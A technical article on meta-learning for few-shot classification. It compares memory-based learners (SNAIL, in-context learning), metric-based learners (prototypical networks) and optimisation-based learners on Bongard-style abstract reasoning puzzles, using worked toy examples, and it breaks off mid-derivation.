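# Memory-based, metric-based and optimisation-based meta-learning for few-shot classification, compared on abstract reasoning tasks

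## Few-shot episodes and Bongard problems

Meta-learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model trains on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one from very little data. An ordinary classifier trains on a single task and needs many examples. Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the difference with animal photographs. A network that can separate cats from dogs may not be able to separate cats from horses, and ten photographs per animal are too few to train a new network for every pair. But the two tasks require much the same skills (finding the animal in the picture, comparing noses and ears), so training on many such pairs can help a model distinguish animals that were never in the training data.

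Meta-learning methods are usually tested on few-shot classification, which means sorting images into classes after a handful of labelled examples. They fall into three families, which differ in how they turn those examples into a classifier. Most of the methods were developed on classes that are kinds of thing, such as animals or handwritten letters. It is much less obvious how they should perform when the class is an abstract concept like "convex" or "more outlined shapes than solid ones".

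### Episodes

An *episode* is one small classification task. In *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016) build each episode by drawing a few classes at random, then two batches of images from those classes. The model learns from the first batch, the labelled *support set*, and classifies the images in the second, the *queries*. An episode with N classes and K labelled examples of each is called *N-way K-shot*. For example, five kinds of animal with one labelled photograph each make a 5-way 1-shot episode, on which random guessing scores 1/N, or 20%.

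A few-shot learner for images typically has two parts. The *backbone* is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called the image's *embedding*. The *head* takes the embeddings of one episode and produces a classifier. A very simple head finds the support example whose embedding is nearest to the query's and copies its label.

*Meta-training* adjusts the learner over many episodes so that its errors on the queries fall. Write S for the support set, Q for the queries with their true labels, p for the distribution from which episodes come, and θ for all the weights that training may change. P_θ(y | x, S) is the probability that the learner assigns to label y for query x, given the support set. Meta-training then looks for

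$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(S,Q)\sim p}\left[\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{(x,y)\in Q} -\log P_{\theta}(y\mid x,S)\right]$$

The term inside the sum is the loss on one query. It is about 0.11 if the learner gives the right label a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gives 0.5, and 2.3 if it gives 0.1. Each training step draws an episode, builds a classifier from S, measures the loss on Q, and moves θ a little in the direction that would have made the loss smaller. The classifier itself then goes in the bin, and the next episode brings new classes. (Vinyals and colleagues maximise the log-probability instead of minimising its negative, and they sum over the queries where the formula averages. Hoppmann and Scholz give a more general version, with any loss function and an explicit stage of "inner learning" on the support set.)

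The loss includes only the queries, so memorising the support set does not lower it. Memorising what a cat looks like also helps little, since the evaluation uses classes that were absent from training. Vinyals and colleagues base their procedure on the principle that "test and train conditions must match", and they warn that the model will do worse as the test tasks differ more from the training tasks.

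All three families fit this formula. *Memory-based* learners take the labelled examples as input and predict the query's label without changing any weights. *Metric-based* learners classify a query by its distance to the support examples or to the average embedding of each class. *Optimisation-based* learners fit some of their weights to the support set, either by gradient steps or by solving an optimisation problem directly.

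*MetaLearnNCA* (2026) calls the memory-based family "black-box and memory-augmented", while *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026) calls it "model-based". The families also overlap somewhat. The second paper places R2-D2, which fits a ridge regression (a form of penalised least squares) on top of learned embeddings, somewhere between the metric-based and optimisation-based families.

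### Bongard's puzzles

Mikhail Bongard, a Soviet computer scientist, printed 100 visual puzzles in the appendix to his 1967 book on pattern recognition. Each puzzle consists of twelve small black-and-white drawings, six on the left and six on the right. The drawings on the left share a concept that the ones on the right lack, and the solver has to put it into words. *Solving Bongard Problems with a Visual Language and Pragmatic Reasoning* (Depeweg, Rothkopf and Jäkel, 2018) gives Bongard's own solution to one of the easy puzzles as "Outline figures | Solid figures". In puzzle 71, which is harder, each drawing on the left has a figure inside a figure that is itself inside another.

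Bongard meant the collection as a challenge to the pattern recognition of the time. According to *A glimpse at the metaphysics of Bongard problems* (Linhares, 2000), he thought that any method which places images in a space and separates the classes with a hyperplane (a flat boundary) was bound to fail, because the two classes interpenetrate like water and a sponge. Some few-shot classification heads do draw flat boundaries, but between learned embeddings rather than raw images. The objection therefore applies to them only if the classes still interpenetrate after the backbone has embedded the images.

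A hundred puzzles are far too few to train a modern network. *BONGARD-LOGO* (Nie, Yu and colleagues, 2020) presents 12,000 new computer-generated puzzles and recasts each as a few-shot episode. The six positive and six negative drawings form the support set. Two further drawings, one positive and one negative, are the queries, and the learner must classify each as positive or negative. This is a 2-way 6-shot task, and guessing scores 50%.

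The original puzzles have no spare drawings, so any queries must come from the twelve provided. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026), in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, hold out one drawing from each side, which leaves five a side to learn from, and repeat this six times with a different pair. This is sensible, but removing drawings can make the concept ambiguous, because Bongard chose them to convey an idea rather than sampling them at random. Depeweg and colleagues point to puzzle 21, where the concept is that a small figure is present and one drawing contains only small figures. Without that drawing, a solver could reasonably conclude that a large figure has to be there too.

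### What classification leaves out

When Bongard problems are recast as few-shot episodes, every answer is right or wrong, no human has to mark it, and the score can be used directly in the meta-training loss. Langenfeld and colleagues, by contrast, needed two human raters to grade rules stated in words, and a single puzzle may have more than one correct rule.

But the solver no longer has to state the rule, as the original task required. *RuleForge* (Xu, Wang and Zheng, 2026) lists the task as verbal rule induction for Bongard's own puzzles and as binary classification for three of the main benchmarks modelled on them. *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022) describes classification as the simpler setting.

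Depeweg and colleagues ran a standard decision tree, a classifier that applies a series of yes-or-no tests to measured features, on Bongard problem 71. It separated all twelve drawings by using small accidental differences in the figures' perimeters, not whether one figure was inside another. Fresh queries would probably expose a rule like that, so the score has to come from queries and not from the support set. However, queries will not expose every wrong rule. Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026) make this precise in *What Makes a Gavagai?* They treat a concept as a set of visual attributes, start with every concept that fits the positive example, and remove those that also fit a negative. If all the remaining concepts give a query the same label, a learner can classify it correctly without knowing which concept is right.

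A correct answer shows only that the learner's rule agrees with the concept on that query. The verbal test, in which the solver states its rule, is also fallible. Langenfeld and colleagues note that a model can state one rule and classify by another. For example, it might claim to separate spirals from non-spirals while relying on a spurious cue. A solver's stated rule therefore needs to be checked against its classifications.

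### Why "convex" is not like "cat"

The right description of a drawing in a Bongard problem depends on the other drawings in the puzzle, whereas a photograph of a cat keeps its label whatever else is in the episode. Linhares shows that a triangle is a single object in puzzle 6 but has to count as three separate line segments in puzzles 85 and 91. A line that crosses another counts as one line in puzzle 85 but is split at the crossing in puzzle 87. A single circle appears in fourteen of the hundred puzzles, and depending on the other drawings it may be an example of a closed curve, a convex shape or a large shape. Nie and colleagues built the same property into their generated puzzles, where an equilateral triangle can represent "equilateral triangle" in one puzzle and "convex" in another.

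According to Linhares, ordinary image recognition assumes a function P(X) that maps an image X to its one correct description. A Bongard solver instead needs P(X, S), where S is the rest of the puzzle. He concludes that no separate perception module could describe the drawings one at a time and pass its descriptions to a reasoner.

Most few-shot learners embed each image separately, but that alone doesn't prevent them from solving Bongard problems. Different coordinates of an embedding can encode that a figure is a triangle, that it is convex and that it is large, and the head can then use the support set to determine which coordinate matters for the current problem. Linhares argues that no finite list of categories covers everything Bongard's drawings can show. This objection has some force, but it only limits which problems such a learner can solve.

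The context seems to matter little for object categories. Vinyals and colleagues tried a version of their model in which the embedding of each image depends on the whole support set. This made no difference on handwritten characters. In five-class tasks with small photographs of objects, it raised accuracy from 41.2% to 44.2% with one example per class and from 56.2% to 57.0% with five.

Ogata and colleagues tested whether pretrained image encoders can use context to identify a concept. They kept the positive image and the queries the same and changed only the negatives, so that the concept was sometimes a shape, sometimes a texture and sometimes a surface pattern. They froze the weights of three large encoders (CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP) and counted a query as positive if its embedding was more similar to the positive example than to the negatives on average. The encoders scored 70% to 75%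 when shape defined the concept, 53% to 60% for texture and 54% to 55% for pattern, where chance is 50%. The negatives always contained the information needed to pick the right attribute, but comparing overall similarity mostly failed to extract it and favoured shape whether or not shape defined the concept.

### Inductive bias

Such a leaning is an *inductive bias*, meaning anything besides the data that makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) define it in nearly the same way in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* Two learners are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and asked for another valid string. One answers "3,4 -> 5" because it continues along the number line, and the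 other answers "3,4 -> 3" because it reuses a familiar character. The data favour neither answer. The six positive and six negative drawings in a Bongard problem likewise fit many rules, so the learner needs some bias to choose between them.

A few-shot learner's bias can come from the architecture of its backbone. For instance, a convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, and Bencomo and colleagues note that such networks learn to classify images from less data than plain fully connected ones. The bias can also come from the head, which may be able to represent only some decision boundaries.

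The starting weights are a further source. These are the weights that the backbone has before any meta-training, and they may be random or the product of earlier training on other data. Griffiths and colleagues argue that pretrained networks can have an entirely different set of biases from networks trained from scratch. (Bencomo and colleagues write of "initial weights" too, but they mean the weights that meta-training produces, from which the network begins each new task.)

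Finally, meta-training extracts whatever structure the training tasks share and, as Bencomo and colleagues describe it, embeds that structure in the learner as a bias on top of the architecture's own. They cite a network that could learn new linguistic rules from 100 examples after meta-training, whereas the same architecture needed roughly 20,000 without it.

These sources are hard to separate in practice. If two methods share a backbone, start from random weights and train on the same episodes, any systematic difference in their scores comes from the head and its learning procedure. Part of that effect may be indirect, however, because different heads lead the backbone to learn different embeddings.

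### A toy episode

In a made-up episode with two-dimensional embeddings, the first coordinate is 1 for a convex figure and -1 for any other, and the second is the figure's size. The concept is "convex", so only the first coordinate matters.

| Role | Embeddings |
|---|---|
| Positive support examples | (1, 0), (1, 4), (1, 8) |
| Negative support examples | (-1, 0), (-1, 4), (-1, 2) |
| Query, truly positive | (1, 1) |
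| Query, truly negative | (-1, 3) |

This is a 2-way 3-shot episode. Size is irrelevant to the concept, but it can mislead a learner because the positives happen to average 4 in size and the negatives 2. On size alone, the first query is closer to the negative average, and the second is halfway between the two averages.

The support set nevertheless contains enough information to classify both queries correctly. The query (1, 1) lies on the line segment between two positives, (1, 0) and (1, 4), and the query (-1, 3) lies on the segment between two negatives, (-1, 2) and (-1, 4). A head that draws a straight boundary can therefore misclassify a query only if it also misclassifies at least one of the six support examples.

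An example like this holds the embedding fixed, so it shows only the bias of the head. Meta-training changes the embedding, and a head that fails here may work well once the backbone has adapted to it. In Vinyals and colleagues' Matching Networks, the only trained weights are those of the embedding functions. If size was irrelevant in nearly all the training episodes, the backbone could learn to shrink the second coordinate to a tenth of its value. The positives would then become (1, 0), (1, 0.4) and (1, 0.8), and almost any reasonable head would classify both queries correctly.

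Shrinking a feature's coordinate works only if that feature seldom matters. If the next puzzle is about size and convexity is the distraction, a backbone that has shrunk the size coordinate has removed most of the information the head needs. A backbone that embeds each image separately therefore has to keep both coordinates at a usable scale, and the head has to work out which one to use from a few labelled points.

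## Memory-based learners: the algorithm and what it favours

Memory-based learners use a neural network to classify from the labelled examples. The designer does not specify how the examples should determine the answer, so meta-training has to find a rule for that as well as a good embedding. During an episode, only the network's internal state changes.

### Storing examples and looking them up

Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016), in *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, gave a neural network an external memory, a table of numbers that it can write to and read from. Their episodes do not separate the support set from the queries. The network sees 50 images in a row from five classes of handwritten characters and has to label each one as it arrives. The correct label comes one step late, so the input at step t consists of image x_t and the label of the image before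 it. Each image is therefore a query when it arrives and a support example once its label follows. If each label came with its own image, the network could copy it straight to the output. Because of the delay, it has to keep a representation of the image until the label arrives and then store the two together.

The labels also change at random between episodes. A character labelled 3 in one episode may be labelled 1 in the next, so storing each character's label in the weights would not help with later episodes.

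To read from the memory, a controller turns the current input into a vector k_t, the key. (The best controller was an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a hidden state from each step to the next.) The network compares the key with every row M_t(i) of the memory, using the cosine of the angle between them, and retrieves a weighted average of the rows:

$$w_t(i)=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(k_t,M_t(i))\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\cos(k_t,M_t(j))\big)},\qquad r_t=\sum_i w_t(i)\,M_t(i)$$

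The network writes by adding the key to the table. A trained gate divides the new entry between the rows the network has just read and the rows it has used least, and the network clears the least-used row before writing. Gradients can pass through the reads and writes, so an error on a late image can adjust how the network stores early ones.

Santoro and colleagues trained the network on 100,000 episodes and tested it on characters that were absent from training. It labelled 82.8% of images correctly the second time a class appeared, 94.9% the fifth time and 98.1% the tenth. An LSTM without the external memory scored 49.5% the second time and 62.5% the tenth. The memory network scored 36.4% even on a class's first appearance, where chance is 20%, probably because an image that matches nothing in memory is likely to belong to a new class. Nine human participants scored 57.3% the second time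 and 92.4% the tenth, but they could not look back at earlier images, so their scores reflect the limits of their memory as well as their learning.

The network also beat a nearest-neighbour classifier that stored every example perfectly. However, the classifier's features came from an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) rather than from meta-training, so the gap may be due to the features and not the memory.

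### SNAIL

A recurrent network has to carry all its information about an episode through its hidden state, one step at a time. Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues (2017), in *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner*, suspected that this was the bottleneck in earlier memory-based learners. Their model, SNAIL, treats the episode as a sequence and gives later positions direct access to earlier ones. For a Bongard problem with six examples a side, the sequence would have thirteen positions, with twelve image-label pairs in random order followed by the unlabelled query. A backbone first embeds each image. The output at the last position is the prediction, and the training loss depends only on that output.

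SNAIL alternates two kinds of layer. A *temporal convolution* combines each position with one a fixed number of steps earlier and appends the result to what the position already holds. The gap doubles from layer to layer, so four layers are enough for thirteen positions. An *attention* layer looks items up by content. It computes a key k_i and a value v_i from each position i, and a search vector q from the position that is doing the looking up. (The usual name for q is the "query", which is unfortunate here.) With d the length of the keys, the layer returns

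$$a_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})},\qquad r=\sum_i a_i v_i$$

This is nearly the same read as in the memory-augmented network, but it uses a scaled dot product instead of cosine similarity and treats the sequence itself as the memory, so it needs no writing scheme. The few-shot version of SNAIL has three attention layers, with a block of convolutions between each layer and the next.

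Mishra and colleagues removed each component in turn. On five-class photograph tasks, removing attention lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points with one example per class, but by 7.7 points with five. This fits their view that convolutions have coarser access to items further back, which matters more as the sequence gets longer.

### One read on the toy episode

The toy episode of convex and non-convex figures illustrates a single attention read. The keys are the embeddings themselves, the values are the labels, and each support example has weight exp(-squared distance to the query).

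| Support example | Squared distance to (1, 1) | Weight | Squared distance to (-1, 3) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), positive | 1 | 0.3679 | 13 | 0.0000 |
| (1, 4), positive | 9 | 0.0001 | 5 | 0.0067 |
| (1, 8), positive | 49 | 0.0000 | 29 | 0.0000 |
| (-1, 0), negative | 5 | 0.0067 | 9 | 0.0001 |
| (-1, 4), negative | 13 | 0.0000 | 1 | 0.3679 |
| (-1, 2), negative | 5 | 0.0067 | 1 | 0.3679 |

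For the query (1, 1), positive examples account for 0.3680 of the total weight of 0.3815, so the vote is 96% positive. For (-1, 3), it is 99% negative. Both classifications are correct because each query has a close neighbour of its own class, even though size misleads a learner that compares class averages.

The result depends on how fast the weights fall off with distance. If the squared distances are first divided by ten, the vote for (1, 1) drops to 47% positive, which is wrong. The rule can also give too much weight to size. A non-convex figure of size 8, at (-1, 8), wrongly gets a vote of more than 99.99% positive because the only example of similar size is convex.

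This failure comes from the form of the read. Apart from the normalisation, the weight on each example depends only on that example and the query, so it cannot reflect the fact that all the positives share a first coordinate while their sizes vary. To use that fact, a network would have to compare the support examples with one another before comparing them with the query, which takes more than one layer. SNAIL has enough layers, but it still has to learn the procedure during meta-training.

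Vinyals and colleagues' Matching Networks use the same kind of weighted vote, with weights based on cosine similarity. On the raw toy embeddings, the cosine version gets both queries right, but only just (65% positive and 55% negative). A cosine lies between -1 and 1, so no example can weigh more than about 7.4 times as much as another. Vinyals and colleagues describe their model as an associative memory that retrieves labels, and also relate it to nearest-neighbour methods. Researchers usually count it as metric-based, though, because the voting rule is fixed and meta-training shapes only the embeddings. Mishra and colleagues point out that SNAIL without its convolutions generalises Matching Networks, so the boundary between memory-based and metric-based methods is partly a matter of convention.

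### A learned rule and its price

Mishra and colleagues wanted a model that could learn the best strategy for its tasks "rather than having the strategy already built-in". Some evidence suggests that their model, SNAIL, does learn its own strategy. When they classified handwritten characters by nearest neighbour on SNAIL's embeddings, accuracy with five classes and one example each was at most 67.7%, against 99.1% for the full model, so most of the classification must happen in the sequence layers. Those layers also transfer to other kinds of image. After training on characters, they reached 50.6% on photographs with only a new backbone, compared with 55.7% for a model trained on photographs throughout.

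However, images of the same class tend to look alike for both characters and photographs of objects, so a rule that exploits this should transfer between them. It is much less clear that it would transfer to Bongard problems, where two drawings can share a concept and look quite different.

Memory-based learners need more training data because they are more flexible. They have to learn from episodes how to use the examples, whereas a nearest-neighbour head has a fixed rule for this. Santoro and colleagues could supply as many episodes as they liked, because 1,200 training characters give about 20 trillion combinations of five. BONGARD-LOGO has only 12,000 puzzles, including those reserved for testing. A flexible network that trains on the same puzzles many times may fit the individual puzzles instead of learning a general way to solve them. When puzzles are scarce, memory-based learners will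 therefore probably do worse than learners with a fixed rule, if that rule is roughly suitable.

Reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, provides weak support. Hoppmann and Scholz report that the best-known recurrent meta-learner, RL², improves a little at first on simulated locomotion tasks, then hardly at all, and they take this as a sign of poor generalisation. But RL² did better than a gradient-based method on running tasks outside its training range, and they could not establish why.

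### The order of the examples

The drawings on each side of a Bongard problem have no order, but a memory-based learner reads them as a sequence. Twelve examples can be arranged in about 479 million ways, and the prediction should be the same for all of them. SNAIL's convolutions treat neighbouring positions differently from distant ones, so swapping two examples can change its prediction. Training on random orders tends to make the network less sensitive to order but does not guarantee the same prediction for every order.

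Attention is better in this respect, because the read is a sum and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. That holds for a single read by the query. SNAIL also applies a *causal mask*, which lets each position use only earlier positions. An example near the start of the sequence then sees fewer of the others than one near the end, and from the second layer on the order matters again. To remove it entirely, a designer has to drop the mask and any information about position. (The context-dependent version of Matching Networks has the same problem, since it runs an LSTM over the support set.)

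### In-context learning

*In-context learning* is the ability of a large language model to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. The prompt acts as the support set, so this is memory-based learning in the sense used here, as is showing a Bongard problem to a vision-language model. Most such models are *transformers*, which consist largely of stacked attention layers. Language models differ from SNAIL mainly in that they are trained on ordinary text rather than purpose-built episodes.

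Researchers have tried to work out what rule a transformer applies to its examples. One candidate is gradient descent, the procedure that ordinary training uses to adjust weights. The idea sounds odd, because the weights do not change, but the algebra is short. Take a linear classifier whose weights start at zero, so that every class gets the same probability. Let x_i be the embedding of support example i, and y_i its label as a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. After one gradient step of size η on n examples, the classifier's scores for a query x are

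$$s(x)=\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i\cdot x)\,y_i$$

up to a constant that is the same for every class. But this is also an attention read without the exponentials, with x_i as the key and y_i as the value. A network can thus compute the classifier's prediction after a training step without ever storing the classifier. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed the equivalence for regression, and Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, extended it to classification.

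In the toy episode, this linear read gives (1, 1) and (-1, 3) the same score and classifies both as positive, which is wrong for the second. Replacing the dot product with exp(-squared distance) turns the read into a gradient step in a richer feature space, which statisticians call a kernel method, and the vote then matches the table. Dragutinović and colleagues show that ordinary softmax attention can perform this kernel step when all embeddings have length one, with a step size that adapts to the query.

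### What trained networks actually do

*Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) stresses that training may not find the weights that would implement an algorithm, even if they exist. To see whether training would find them, Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single attention layer, without the exponentials, on random linear regression problems with ten examples each. Its predictions matched those of one gradient step almost perfectly, and after a simple rescaling its weights were nearly the same as the ones they had constructed by hand. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and behaved like a variant that also corrects for the curvature of the loss.

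Dragutinović and colleagues ran a similar test on classification, with five classes and 100 labelled points. A trained softmax layer closely matched the kernel step. It also learned how quickly the weights should fall off with distance, the setting that decided the first query in the toy episode. When they fixed this rate at an unsuitable value, most of the advantage over linear attention disappeared. Some of their networks learned a different strategy, attending to the *most distant* examples and ruling out their labels.

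Nearest-neighbour rules are another candidate. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, proved that gradient descent can train one softmax attention layer to copy the label of the closest example, provided that training starts from a suitable initialisation and the data points lie on a sphere. The weights grow until attention falls almost entirely on one example. Wu and Cao (2026), in *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction...*, proved that one attention layer cannot take a majority vote among neighbours in a single pass, for any odd number of neighbours from three up to two fewer than the number of examples. It can if it produces intermediate steps, each of which picks out the next neighbour and masks it from later steps.

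Two papers dispute the gradient-descent account. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. The deeper networks of von Oswald and colleagues also apply a curvature correction, so the two accounts seem closer than this suggests. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) raises a more serious objection. It considers the claims of equivalence too strong for language models trained on natural text, and cites these models' sensitivity to the order of examples. A gradient step on the whole support set sums over the examples, so their order should make no difference.

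*Towards Understanding How Transformers Learn In-context Through a Representation Learning Lens* (2023) also proves that the output of one softmax attention layer always equals a gradient step on some associated model. If the equivalence holds for every such layer, it cannot be used to distinguish a layer that has learned a good rule from one that has learned a bad one.

These experiments use small networks and synthetic vectors, so they are weak evidence of how a transformer would handle a Bongard problem. But they do affect how to interpret comparisons between the families, because attention can implement rules that closely resemble metric-based and optimisation-based learning. If a memory-based learner scores lower than a metric-based one, the likely explanation is that training did not find the better rule, rather than that the network could not represent it.

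### Image classifiers built as sequence models

Some recent few-shot classifiers apply in-context learning directly to images. *Context-Aware Meta-Learning* (2023) introduces CAML, which embeds the images with a frozen pretrained backbone, attaches a fixed code for each label, and passes the results to a sequence model with no causal mask. The label codes have the same length and are equally far apart, so no class has a special position. After its sequence model trains on few-shot tasks from large image collections, CAML can classify images from new benchmarks without meta-training on their classes or fine-tuning on the support set, which is one way to address the shortage of episodes.

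*Unsupervised Meta-Learning via In-Context Learning* (2024) uses a similar design. It plots the embeddings from one task on bird photographs before and after they pass through the transformer, and the classes form tighter, better separated clusters afterwards. A single example is weak evidence, but Bongard problems require this kind of adjustment to context. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) trains another model of this type on Meta-Album, a collection of 30 image datasets from ten domains, with a backbone pretrained on ImageNet photographs.

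With a pretrained backbone, the sequence model does not have to learn visual features itself, but freezing the backbone limits the model to the information in the backbone's embeddings. The sequence model can change how much each feature counts in a given episode, but it cannot recover a property such as convexity if the embedding has lost it.

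## Metric-based learners: the algorithm and what it favours

In a metric-based learner, the designer fixes the rule for using the labelled examples, usually by comparing distances, and meta-training learns only the embeddings. If the rule doesn't suit a concept, the backbone has to produce embeddings for which the rule still works.

### Prototypical Networks

The best-known metric-based learner is the prototypical network, or ProtoNet, from Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. They were worried about overfitting to a handful of examples, so they wanted a classifier with "a very simple inductive bias". The head averages the embeddings f_θ(x) of each class's support examples S_k to get the class's *prototype*, and turns the squared distances from the query to the prototypes into probabilities:

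$$c_k=\frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i\in S_k} f_\theta(x_i),\qquad P_\theta(y=k\mid x,S)=\frac{\exp\big(-\lVert f_\theta(x)-c_k\rVert^2\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(-\lVert f_\theta(x)-c_j\rVert^2\big)}$$

The class with the nearest prototype gets the highest probability. The head has no weights, so the query loss trains only the backbone.

Averaging suits squared distance because the average of a set of points is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them. Snell and colleagues also show that the formula gives the correct probabilities if the embeddings of each class form a round Gaussian cloud around its prototype, with all clouds the same size and all classes equally common.

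### A straight boundary between two averages

A Bongard problem has only two classes, so there are two prototypes, c₊ and c₋. Let z be the embedding of the query. The log-odds that the query is positive are the difference between the two squared distances, and the ‖z‖² terms cancel:

$$s(z)=\lVert z-c_-\rVert^2-\lVert z-c_+\rVert^2=2\,(c_+-c_-)\cdot\Big(z-\frac{c_++c_-}{2}\Big)$$

This is a linear classifier. Its weights point from the negative prototype to the positive one, and its boundary bisects the line between them at a right angle. These two averages determine the direction of the weights, whereas a linear classifier could in general use any direction.

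In the toy episode of convex and non-convex figures, the positives average (1, 4) and the negatives (-1, 2).

| Query | Squared distance to (1, 4) | Squared distance to (-1, 2) | Score s | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), truly positive | 9 | 5 | -4 | Negative (wrong) |
| (-1, 3), truly negative | 5 | 1 | -4 | Negative (right) |

Both queries get the same score, which corresponds to a 1.8% probability of being positive, so the second answer is right only by luck. The prototypes differ by 2 in both convexity and size, so the classifier weights the two features equally, and its boundary is where convexity plus size equals 3. Size determines how the first query is classified, even though it is irrelevant to the concept.

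Even in the support set, the positive example (1, 0) falls on the negative side of the boundary, and the negative example (-1, 4) lies exactly on it. A ProtoNet never checks its boundary against the support examples, so it cannot correct either problem.

The backbone can do this by shrinking the size coordinate. When that coordinate is a tenth of its original scale, the first query gets a 98% probability of being positive. Snell and colleagues suggest that a linear head is enough because the embedding function can learn all the non-linearity the task needs. A Bongard solver therefore needs one embedding that works for every puzzle.

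### One cluster per class

An average represents a class well only if the class members lie close together. Examples of "triangle" or "large" could plausibly form one cluster in a suitable embedding, but either-or concepts are harder to represent with an average.

Suppose each drawing contains two figures, and the concept is that both are solid or both are outlined. Each figure has one coordinate, which is 1 if the figure is solid and -1 if it is outlined. The positives are then at (1, 1) and (-1, -1), and the negatives at (1, -1) and (-1, 1). With equal numbers of examples at each point, both prototypes are (0, 0), so the head cannot tell the classes apart, and no other straight boundary would separate them either. The backbone would need to add a coordinate for "same fill", which it can do in principle because both figures are in the same drawing.

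Allen, Shelhamer and colleagues (2019), in *Infinite Mixture Prototypes for Few-Shot Learning*, tested prototypes on alphabets, a natural either-or class whose members are letters that may look nothing alike. With ten alphabets and ten characters from each, a ProtoNet scored about 65% and a nearest-neighbour learner scored 92%. Their own method, which starts a new cluster when an example is too far from the existing ones, also scored 92%.

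However, the queries were new drawings of characters already in the support set. A learner could therefore succeed by recognising the character, without learning what the alphabet's letters have in common. A nearest-neighbour rule would be much less useful in a Bongard problem whose queries look unlike all twelve examples.

Meta-training moved characters from the same alphabet somewhat closer together. In a separate test on alphabets seen in training, the ProtoNet scored 92.4% on characters from its training data and 77.7% on other characters from those alphabets.

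In Vinyals and colleagues' Matching Networks, each support example contributes separately to the prediction instead of being averaged with others in its class. With one example per class, the average is just that example, so the two methods differ only in their choice of distance. With more examples, averaging helps if a class is compact, but keeping the examples separate helps if it is scattered. On *miniImageNet*, a standard set of small object photographs, Allen and colleagues found that prototypes scored 66.1% and nearest neighbours 59.4% with five examples per class, the reverse of the result for alphabets.

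### Every direction counts equally

Squared distance adds up the differences in all coordinates, including those irrelevant to the concept. Suppose an irrelevant feature varies independently of the class, with variance σ² in both classes. The two class averages will still differ in this feature by chance, and with K examples per class, this difference has variance 2σ²/K, or σ²/3 when K is six. One such difference may do little harm, but an embedding can have a hundred or more coordinates, and the effects of the irrelevant ones add up.

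The textbook remedy is linear discriminant analysis, which gives less weight to directions in which the members of a class vary a lot. It would work perfectly on the toy episode, where convexity does not vary within a class and size does. But it needs an estimate of how all the features vary together, and Cao, Law and Fidler (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning*, point out that a few examples are not enough for a stable one. (Standardising each feature within the episode is a cruder remedy that would also correct the toy query.)

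*Probing Few-Shot Generalization with Attributes* (Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2020) builds episodes in which the class is an attribute, such as "smiling" or "wearing eyeglasses". The same face can be positive in one episode and negative in the next, as in a Bongard problem. The paper compares several heads on the same fixed embeddings, including a nearest-prototype head, which weights all features equally, and a logistic regression, which learns a separate weight for each feature. On embeddings from a network trained to predict other attributes, with 20 examples per class, logistic regression reached 78.9% accuracy on faces and 88.2% on shoes, compared with 77.2% and 85.5% for the prototype head. It was also more accurate in most of the paper's other comparisons.

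The advantage disappeared when the head was part of meta-training from the start. The ProtoNet scored 75.3% on faces, compared with 73.4% for a learner that fits its last layer by gradient steps. So a head that performs better on a fixed embedding will not necessarily perform better when it is included in meta-training.

In the same experiments, the ProtoNet scored 87.1% on face attributes from its training episodes but only 75.1% on held-out ones. The held-out attributes were not harder in themselves, since a network trained on labels for both sets scored 87.9% on the training attributes and 89.2% on the held-out ones. Ren and colleagues argue that training on episodes encourages the backbone to discard attributes that are not useful at the time. Shrinking the size coordinate in the toy episode carries the same risk.

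### Embedding each image separately

The basic ProtoNet computes each embedding from one image alone. Vinyals and colleagues call such embeddings "myopic" because the rest of the support set has no influence on them. An embedding can still represent relations within a drawing, such as one figure being inside another, because the backbone receives the whole drawing. The backbone can encode such a relation in a coordinate, but it has to learn to do so from the training puzzles.

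Features like size are still difficult to handle because they matter in some puzzles and mislead in others. The prototypes adapt to the puzzle, but only through class averages. In the toy episode, size varies widely within each class, and averaging the examples removes this information.

TADAM, one of the methods Ren and colleagues tested, partly gets around this by using the average features of an episode to adjust the backbone. On the attribute tasks, it beat the ProtoNet by about one percentage point on faces and three to four on shoes. This modestly supports the idea that context helps when the class is an attribute.

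### How many examples are enough?

Cao and colleagues derived a lower bound on a ProtoNet's accuracy with K examples per class. Take a query from class a in an episode with classes a and b. The prediction is correct if α, the squared distance to the wrong prototype minus that to the right one, is positive. A one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability of this by E[α]²/(Var(α) + E[α]²). If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, working out the mean and bounding the variance gives

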